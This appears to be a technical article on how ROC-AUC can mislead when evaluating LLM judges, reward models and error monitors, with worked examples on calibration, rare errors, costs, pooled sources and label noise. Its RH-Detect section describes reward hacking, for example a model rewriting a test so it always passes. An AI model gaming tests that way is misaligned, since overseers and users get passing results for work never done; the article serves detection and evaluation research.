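Claude Opus 4.7 and the fine-tuned judge scored the same responses, but their average scores were 4.4 points apart. An operator who flagged every response scored below 7 would flag nearly all of them using Claude Opus 4.7's scores, but only about one in ten using the fine-tuned judge's.

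ROC-AUC would not reveal this difference in level either, since adding 4.4 points to every score leaves their order unchanged. An operator can correct it by setting a suitable threshold for each judge, which requires some labeled responses. Lyu and Thompson also calibrated the judges' scores, using worker ratings to convert them to the workers' scale. This almost eliminated the average difference, but it made the judges no better at identifying which responses workers had rated highly. The calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings.

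A judge can come close to the workers' average score and still get the share of acceptable responses wrong. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.12 points above the workers on average, the smallest difference of any judge, yet it rated 78.4% of responses acceptable. Its scores varied less than the workers' and clustered near the threshold for acceptable, so a small shift moved many responses across it.

The study also found that judges with higher pairwise accuracy were no better at identifying which tasks had higher average ratings. In one comparison, the researchers switched the fine-tuned judge from scoring responses separately to scoring about five responses to a task together, with examples in the prompt. Its pairwise accuracy rose from 0.596 to 0.658, but its correlation with the workers' average scores for each task fell from 0.215 to 0.096. The correlation also fell on a separate set of tasks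 and workers.

Seeing several responses together probably encouraged the judge to score them relative to one another, which improves ranking but discards information about how good the group is as a whole. The examples and the output format changed at the same time, so grouping alone may not explain the result. The judge's rank correlation with workers across all individual responses also rose, from 0.214 to 0.263, so its ROC-AUC for separating acceptable from unacceptable responses might have risen too.

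Only one worker rated each response, and people rate differently, which limits how closely any judge could match the ratings. Even the best judge ranked responses only slightly better than a simple statistical model trained on the words in the responses, with a pairwise accuracy of 0.658 compared with 0.643.

### Choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning

The level and reliability of scores can also matter when developers use them for training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models for software agents, which read a project's code, edit it and run commands to fix a reported problem. The reward model scores the record of one attempt from 0 to 1, based on the probabilities of the verdict words "YES" and "NO".

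Early in the project, the researchers had two reward models that looked equally good at selecting the best of several attempts. Model A raised the share of problems solved by 4.7 percentage points and Model B by 4.5. But when the researchers used them as the reward in reinforcement learning, training improved steadily with Model A but became unstable and collapsed with Model B.

The two models differed on other measures. Model A's ROC-AUC was 0.095 higher, and its expected calibration error was about a third of Model B's. Expected calibration error measures how far scores are from actual success rates. Researchers sort the attempts into groups with similar scores, then average the gaps:

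ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct in group b − average score in group b|

Here n_b is the number of attempts in group b and n is the total number. If the attempts in a group have an average score of 0.9 but only 60% are correct, the gap is 0.3. Unlike ROC-AUC, this measure depends on the scores' actual values, so halving every score could make the result much worse.

Shum and colleagues argue that selection depends only on which attempt ranks first, while reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the attempts, including failed ones that came close. A reward model can therefore select well even if it ranks the rest badly. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison has only two models, which differed in both ROC-AUC and calibration, so it can't show which difference caused the collapse, or whether some other property did.

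The ROC-AUC in their later experiments is also ambiguous, because the researchers calculated it over 32 attempts at each of 500 problems together, so almost all the pairs compare attempts at different problems. A reward model could raise it by giving lower scores to attempts at hard problems, which wouldn't help separate good attempts from bad ones at the same problem during reinforcement learning. Calculating ROC-AUC separately for each problem would test their explanation more directly.

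Their controlled experiments produced less dramatic results. The researchers trained reward models on different ratios of successful to failed attempts and tested them on attempts by two coding models, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max. "Best of 32" is the share of problems solved when the reward model picks one of 32 attempts.

| Successful : failed | Best of 32: Flash | Best of 32: Max | ROC-AUC: Flash | ROC-AUC: Max | ECE: Flash | ECE: Max |
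|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 62.0% | 71.0% | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 60.8% | 70.2% | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 61.0% | 69.4% | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 61.6% | 71.8% | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 60.2% | 70.6% | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 |

ROC-AUC and best-of-32 results mostly rose together. On Flash's attempts, the 2:1 ratio was best on every measure. On Max's, 2:1 had the highest ROC-AUC but 1:4 gave the best selection, solving only four more of the 500 problems than 2:1. Calibration followed selection less closely than ROC-AUC did. On Max's attempts, the 1:4 model had almost twice the calibration error of the 1:1 model but solved eight more problems.

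The amount of training data also affected the measures differently. Best-of-32 selection improved up to about 25,000 examples and then gained little, while the separation between successful and failed attempts kept getting clearer up to 100,000. A developer who looked only at best-of-32 results would have had little reason to collect the extra data.

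## Where ROC-AUC misleads about a judge

An operator flags responses at one threshold, while ROC-AUC averages performance over all thresholds. Two judges with the same ROC-AUC can therefore perform very differently at the threshold the operator uses.

### Equal areas, unequal judges

Suppose Judge A gives its lowest scores to 60% of faulty responses and scores everything else at random. Judge B gives its highest scores to 60% of clean responses and scores everything else at random. Both have a ROC-AUC of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80.

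| False-alarm rate | Recall, Judge A | Recall, Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 62% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 68% | 50% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |

The ROC curves of Judge A and Judge B cross at a false-alarm rate of about 29%. An operator who can tolerate only 5% false alarms needs Judge A, while one who must catch every error and can check 40% of the clean responses needs Judge B.

Hand (2009) writes in *Measuring classifier performance* that ROC curves often cross because researchers mostly compare classifiers that are already similar. Hand cites an earlier comparison on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that was at least as good as the rest at every threshold.

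Many operators fix the number of responses they can check, not the false-alarm rate. For this case, Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove an identity that links ROC-AUC to recall. If p is the error prevalence and the operator checks the lowest-scoring responses first, then:

average recall over all review budgets = p/2 + (1 − p) × ROC-AUC

The average runs from checking nothing to checking everything, so a budget of 80% counts as much as one of 5%. They also show how recall at one budget determines the error rate among the responses that nobody checks:

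remaining error rate = p × (1 − recall) / (1 − share checked)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses are faulty and the operator can check 50. Judge A's 50 lowest-ranked responses are all faulty, so checking them leaves an error rate of 15.8% among the 950 unchecked responses. Judge B's lowest 50 include only about 19 faulty responses, which leaves an error rate of 19.0%. Averaged over all budgets, however, both judges have a recall of 74%.

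Gulati and Wunder found a similar gap in practice. They compared two scores from the same judging run: the probability of the word "YES", and a probe trained on the model's internal activations. For Qwen2.5 on grade-school mathematics, they could not establish a difference in ROC-AUC. But when an operator could check only 5% of the answers, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Across three models and two sets of problems, its advantage at that 5% limit ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 points. The probe needs labeled answers from the setting where the operator will use it. Its ROC-AUC fell in every test on a different set of problems, though those tests also changed the numerical precision and the length limit on answers.

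Recall at the right budget can still overstate a judge's value if the operator reruns the flagged prompts instead of having a person check the answers. A rerun helps only when it corrects a wrong answer, and it can also make a right answer wrong. Gulati and Wunder reran 10% of the grade-school problems in two experiments. Choosing the problems with the probe improved accuracy more than choosing at random in both experiments, but it improved accuracy more than choosing by the "YES" probability only for the weaker judge.

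Calculating the area over only the false-alarm rates that matter partly fixes this problem. Recall at one or two chosen false-alarm rates is easier to interpret.

### When errors are rare

ROC-AUC does not change with error prevalence, which makes datasets easier to compare but hides how many flags will be wrong. With recall R and false-alarm rate F:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Suppose a judge with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate checks 10,000 responses. If half of them are faulty, it flags 4,000 faulty responses and 500 clean ones, so its precision is 89%. If only 2% are faulty, it flags 160 faulty responses and 980 clean ones, and its precision falls to 14%. For half the flags to be correct when 2% of responses are faulty, the judge would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.6% at the same recall.

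Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead readers when one class is much larger than the other, because readers easily misinterpret specificity, the share of clean cases that a classifier passes. Even at 90% specificity, a classifier wrongly flags 10% of clean cases, and these can outnumber all the correct flags when the clean class is very large. They recommend plotting precision against recall at each threshold, which would show the 14% directly.

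Researchers often summarise that plot by its area, and many consider this area better than ROC-AUC for imbalanced data. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) identifies 424 papers that make or cite some version of this claim, and disputes it. It argues that the two areas weight a judge's mistakes differently, and that imbalance alone does not make one weighting better.

A small example shows the difference. Average precision is a common way to calculate the area under the precision–recall curve. Going down a list from the most suspicious response, one records the precision at each faulty response and then averages the values. Suppose three of ten responses are faulty and a judge ranks them 2nd, 4th and 8th:

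average precision = (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8) / 3 = 0.46

Suppose a judge ranks ten responses from most to least likely to be faulty, and the three faulty ones come 2nd, 4th and 8th. The judge orders 13 of the 21 pairs of faulty and sound responses correctly, so its ROC-AUC is 13/21, or 0.62. Its average precision is 0.46. Moving the top faulty response from 2nd to 1st place raises average precision to 0.63, while moving the bottom one from 8th to 7th raises it only to 0.48. Either change raises ROC-AUC to 0.67, because each corrects one pair.

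Average precision gives extra weight to the top of the list, which suits an operator who will check only the most suspicious responses. But responses from tasks with many errors tend to fill the top, so average precision gives more credit for improving a judge on those tasks than on tasks where errors are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* describes this as a fairness problem when the groups are people instead of tasks.

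A precision–recall curve also applies only to the prevalence of the test set. About 72% of ReaLMistake's responses are faulty, so even random flagging has a precision of about 0.72, and a curve drawn from that benchmark would greatly overstate precision for a service where 2% of responses contain errors. An operator can instead estimate precision by putting the expected prevalence into the formula above, along with the judge's recall and false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold. This works only if errors in use are as hard for the judge to detect as those in the test.

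### What a missed error costs

The best threshold also depends on how costly a missed error is compared with a false alarm. Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses are faulty, and two judges give only scores of 4 and 8:

| Judge | Responses scored 4 | Responses scored 8 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 faulty, 100 clean | 100 faulty, 700 clean | 0.69 |
| D | 160 faulty, 240 clean | 40 faulty, 560 clean | 0.75 |

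Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1 and a missed error a penalty of r. If the operator flags the 4s, the total penalty is 100r + 100 with Judge C and 40r + 240 with Judge D. Judge C has the lower total when r is 2 (300 against 320), despite its lower ROC-AUC, but Judge D does when r is 3 (360 against 400).

Hand's main objection to ROC-AUC concerns these costs. Hand assumes that an operator always picks the threshold with the lowest cost for a given r. If r is uncertain, one can average that lowest cost over a range of values of r, giving more weight to the likelier ones. ROC-AUC corresponds to such an average, but the judge's own scores determine the weights.

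Judge C's 8s include seven clean responses for each faulty one, so flagging them breaks even when r is 7. Since 80% of its responses have that score, ROC-AUC puts 80% of the weight on r = 7. The other 20% goes to r = 1, the break-even point for its 4s. For Judge D, ROC-AUC puts 60% of the weight on r = 14 and 40% on r = 1.5. With the costs of the two mistakes scaled to add up to 2, the average lowest cost per response is:

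4p(1 − p)(1 − ROC-AUC)

This gives 0.20 for Judge C and 0.16 for Judge D, but the two figures rest on different assumptions about how bad a missed error is relative to a false alarm. Hand calls this incoherent, because that depends on the problem, not the judge. Hand's proposed replacement, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that ROC-AUC remains valid as a measure of ranking despite the objection, because the chance that a random clean response outscores a random faulty one doesn't depend on misclassification costs. They also dispute the assumption that operators always find the threshold that minimizes these costs, since the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next.

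Their alternative draws the share of the total cost that belongs to a missed error evenly between 0 and 1. Separately, it picks a random response and uses that response's score as the threshold. The average cost is then:

2p(1 − p)(1 − ROC-AUC) + (p² + (1 − p)²) / 2

This is 0.44 for Judge C and 0.42 for Judge D. Every judge is now evaluated over the same range of costs, so the comparison is coherent. But the threshold is chosen without regard to the costs, which no careful operator would do.

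The reply therefore justifies ROC-AUC as a general summary, but not as a guide to a decision whose costs are known. In that case an operator should calculate the cost directly, as in the comparison at r = 2 and r = 3. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) similarly advise choosing thresholds by a method that fits what is known about the conditions of use, then comparing the expected losses.

### Which mistakes do more harm in training

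Missed errors and false alarms also do unequal harm when a judge's verdicts serve as rewards in training. For a judge that only passes or flags responses, ROC-AUC is the average of recall and the share of clean responses passed, so it weights the two error rates equally. ROC-AUC is 0.80 both for a strict judge with 90% recall and a 30% false-alarm rate, and for a lenient judge with 70% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate.

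Suppose the model in training gets 900 of 1,000 hard problems wrong. The strict judge rewards 90 wrong answers and 70 right ones, so 56% of its rewards go to wrong answers. The lenient judge rewards 270 wrong answers and 90 right ones, which raises that share to 75%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) argues that endorsing a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because endorsing it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

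The judges assessed stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. In the baseline, the stronger model argued for its own answer. In the debate version, a critic also read the answer and said whether it agreed. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic cut the share of wrong answers the judge endorsed by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers the judge rejected stayed about the same. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and debate did not help.

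Elasky and colleagues did not train models on these verdicts, so the claimed difference in harm is untested. It also depends on the training method. Some methods compare each answer's reward with the average for its prompt. If two of four answers are right and the judge rejects one of them, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, and training pushes the model away from that right answer as much as from the wrong ones. If the judge instead accepts both right answers and one wrong one, the average is 0.75 and training pushes the model towards the mistake. Both errors are harmful, and a judge's recall and false-alarm rate show which it makes more often.

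### Good ranking with bad probabilities

A judge can have a perfect ROC-AUC and still assign probabilities that are far too high. If it scores every faulty response at 0.97, an operator who flags everything below 0.5 will catch no errors.

A judge's ranking can improve while its probabilities get worse. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, in which a model satisfies an evaluation without doing the intended task, for example by rewriting a test so that it always passes. The benchmark combines eleven public datasets, and the main experiments use 5,021 items from six of them. Hacking is the faulty class, and a higher score means more suspicion of hacking.

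The researchers fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to answer "YES" or "NO", each time leaving out one dataset and testing on it. Besides expected calibration error, they measured the quality of its probabilities with the Brier score and log loss. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for hacking and 0 otherwise. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. It is much larger for confident mistakes, rising from 1.2 when the true label gets a probability of 0.3 to 4.6 when it gets 0.01.

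| Average over the six datasets | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC (higher is better) | 0.859 | 0.895 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.180 | 0.190 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.550 | 1.373 |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.213 | 0.192 |

The rise in log loss means that fine-tuning made the model much more confident in some of its mistakes. Expected calibration error improved slightly, so it would not have revealed the problem on its own. On one small dataset, ROC-AUC rose from 0.977 to 0.982, but accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 93.0% to 82.7%.

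An operator with labeled responses can correct for this by recalibrating the scores or choosing a new threshold. Calibration matters more when nobody will make that correction, or when a system uses the probability directly, either as a training reward or to estimate how many errors remain.

### One number for several sources

Combining datasets can greatly affect ROC-AUC. In RH-Detect, about 71% of the pairs match a clean item from one source with a faulty item from another, as calculated from each source's size and class balance. Quan and colleagues therefore report the average of the separate ROC-AUCs of the six sources as well as the pooled ROC-AUC.

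| Judge | Pooled | Average of six sources | Two agent sources | Other four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 0.878 | 0.978 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 0.902 | 0.978 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 0.847 | 0.958 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 0.791 | 0.913 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 0.871 | 0.805 |

Qwen 3.5 Flash leads narrowly on the pooled figure, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite leads on the average. Pooling can lower a judge's score as well as raise it. GPT-5 Nano's score falls by 0.040, which could happen if its overall tendency to flag errors varies between sources, or because the two largest sources supply 73% of the items.

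The last two columns show that judges can do much worse on MALT and TRACE, which contain long records of AI agents using tools. At a threshold of 0.5, every judge except GPT-5 Nano has recall 25 to 28 percentage points lower on these two sources than on the rest. They supply only 19% of the items, so the weakness barely shows in a pooled score of 0.96. That score would badly mislead an operator who wants to monitor agents. The items in the two groups also differ in length, type of task and labeling method, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these causes the drop.

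Averaging ROC-AUC over sources also has a drawback, because it gives a source with 100 items the same weight as one with 2,046. Publishing each source's ROC-AUC lets readers choose the weights that fit their use.

ReaLMistake has the imbalance between sources that RH-Detect largely avoids. The counts that Kamoi and colleagues give for its three tasks add up as follows:

| Responses by | Faulty | Clean | Share faulty |
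|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 262 | 158 | 62% |
| Llama 2 70B | 387 | 93 | 81% |
| Total | 649 | 251 | 72% |

A judge that could recognise only which model wrote a response would have a ROC-AUC of 0.61, both on the fact verifications alone and on all three tasks together. A judge that can also detect errors gains less from recognising the model. If its ROC-AUC is 0.70 on each model's responses, and its scores follow normal distributions of equal width, adding a well-chosen bonus to the score of every GPT-4 response would raise its ROC-AUC on the pooled responses to about 0.73.

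DeepSeek-GRM-27B scores 72.2 and the Bradley–Terry model scores 69.3, a gap of about three points. It is unclear from the published results whether these figures were computed by pooling the 900 responses or by averaging across the six sets.

### How far chance can move the area

The same comparison shows how much the measured area depends on the sample of responses. With 649 faulty and 251 clean responses, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an area of 0.72 a standard error of 0.0175, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.686 to 0.754. Averaging six separate areas instead of pooling the responses would give a similar standard error, about 0.018.

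Two judges' intervals can overlap even when the difference between the judges is well established, because both judges score the same responses. If a sample happens to contain many subtle errors, both areas fall, and much of that bad luck cancels out of the difference. For standard errors s₁ and s₂, and a correlation ρ between the two areas across samples:

SE of the difference = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

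The table applies this to the 2.9-point lead of DeepSeek-GRM-27B, treating the results as pooled.

| Correlation ρ | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 to 7.9 points |
| 0.5 | −0.6 to 6.4 points |
| 0.8 | 0.7 to 5.1 points |

The lead is clearly above zero only if the correlation is high. Calculating the correlation requires both judges' scores for each response, which published areas do not include. Without those scores, it is uncertain which judge is better.

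A paired bootstrap avoids estimating ρ separately. The researcher draws a sample of the same size from the test set, with replacement, calculates both judges' ROC-AUCs on it and records the difference. After many draws, the middle 95% of the differences forms the 95% confidence interval for the difference. If a prompt has several responses, they should be sampled together because they are not independent.

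Quan and colleagues used this method to test how the input affects a judge. On 800 items, removing the written reasoning from the transcripts lowered Qwen Flash's ROC-AUC by 0.028, with an interval from 0.014 to 0.043. For GPT-5 Nano the change was zero, with an interval from −0.030 to 0.028. That interval includes a drop as large as Qwen Flash's, so the result does not show that the reasoning is irrelevant to GPT-5 Nano.

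These intervals account only for the choice of test items, not for a change of prompt wording, a new type of error or mistakes in the labels.

### Wrong labels

Suppose a share α of the responses labeled clean are really faulty, and a share β of those labeled faulty are really clean. If the mislabeling has nothing to do with the judge's scores, the measured area is:

measured ROC-AUC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (true ROC-AUC − 0.5)

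With α and β both at 5%, a true area of 0.90 appears as 0.86, and a true area of 0.60 appears as 0.59. Random mislabeling therefore brings judges' scores closer together, but on a large enough test set it does not change their order.

Labeling errors can make ROC-AUC rank a worse judge above a better one when the worse judge makes the same mistakes as the labeler. Suppose 100 of 200 responses are faulty, but the labeling model marks ten of the faulty ones as clean. One judge gives all 100 faulty responses the same low score. The other gives that low score only to the 90 that the labeler caught and scores the remaining ten like clean responses.

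| Judge | True ROC-AUC | Measured ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Finds all 100 errors | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Misses the same ten as the labeler | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, observed large distortions of this kind in a related task. They ranked seven measures of a language model's confidence in its own answers by ROC-AUC, first using human labels of which answers were correct and then using labels from automatic methods, which ranged from exact matching against a reference to language models.

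The confidence measure that ranked first with human labels often fell several places with automatic ones. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answering trivia questions, its average rank among seven measures was 1.5 when the automatic labels agreed well with people (an F1 above 0.7), 6.0 when they were moderately accurate, and 6.3 when they were poor. Random mislabeling would be unlikely to cause this, and Ilia and Aziz link the distortions to correlations between the confidence scores and the automatic labelers' mistakes. Their sets had only 100 questions each, and usually only one person labeled each answer.

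Few studies check for the problem. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, about 60% of which reported ROC-AUC. They found that 61 of the papers used automatic labels, and only 14 of those 61 compared the labels with human judgements.

Expert labels, as in ReaLMistake, reduce this risk, but experts miss some errors too. People can check the labels by relabelling a random sample of responses, including those where the judge and the label agree, because reviewing only the disagreements would favour the judge under test.

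### What to report beside the area

A ROC-AUC is more useful when a study also publishes the figures that the area leaves out:

| Figure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate | Name the rate before testing, for example 5%, and choose the threshold on separate responses |
| Precision in use | Combine recall and the false-alarm rate with the expected error prevalence |
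| Area for each source | Calculate ROC-AUC separately for each task and each model that wrote responses, and give the number of clean and faulty responses |
| Calibration | Give the Brier score or log loss if the scores are probabilities, and the share of responses flagged at the default threshold if they are not |
| Interval for each difference between judges | Resample the same prompts for both judges |

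A report should also give the judging prompt, the form of the input and the method for reading the score, because each can change the ROC-AUC. In Quan and colleagues' tests, removing written reasoning raised one small model's ROC-AUC from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered Qwen Flash's.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many clean responses. ReaLMistake has 251, so a 5% rate is 12 or 13 false alarms and a 1% rate is two or three. Measuring a 1% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 clean responses. A benchmark made mostly of faulty responses therefore provides little evidence about how a judge performs at the strict thresholds an operator needs when errors are rare.

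Estimating how many responses are correct in use requires another set of labels. Lee and colleagues calculated the uncertainty for a judge with a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10% that passes 30% of a very large set of responses. They found that about 200 labeled examples, split equally between faulty and clean, narrow the 95% interval for the true share of correct responses to less than 10 percentage points. Fewer are enough if the researcher first labels a small pilot sample and then collects more of whichever class adds most to the uncertainty.
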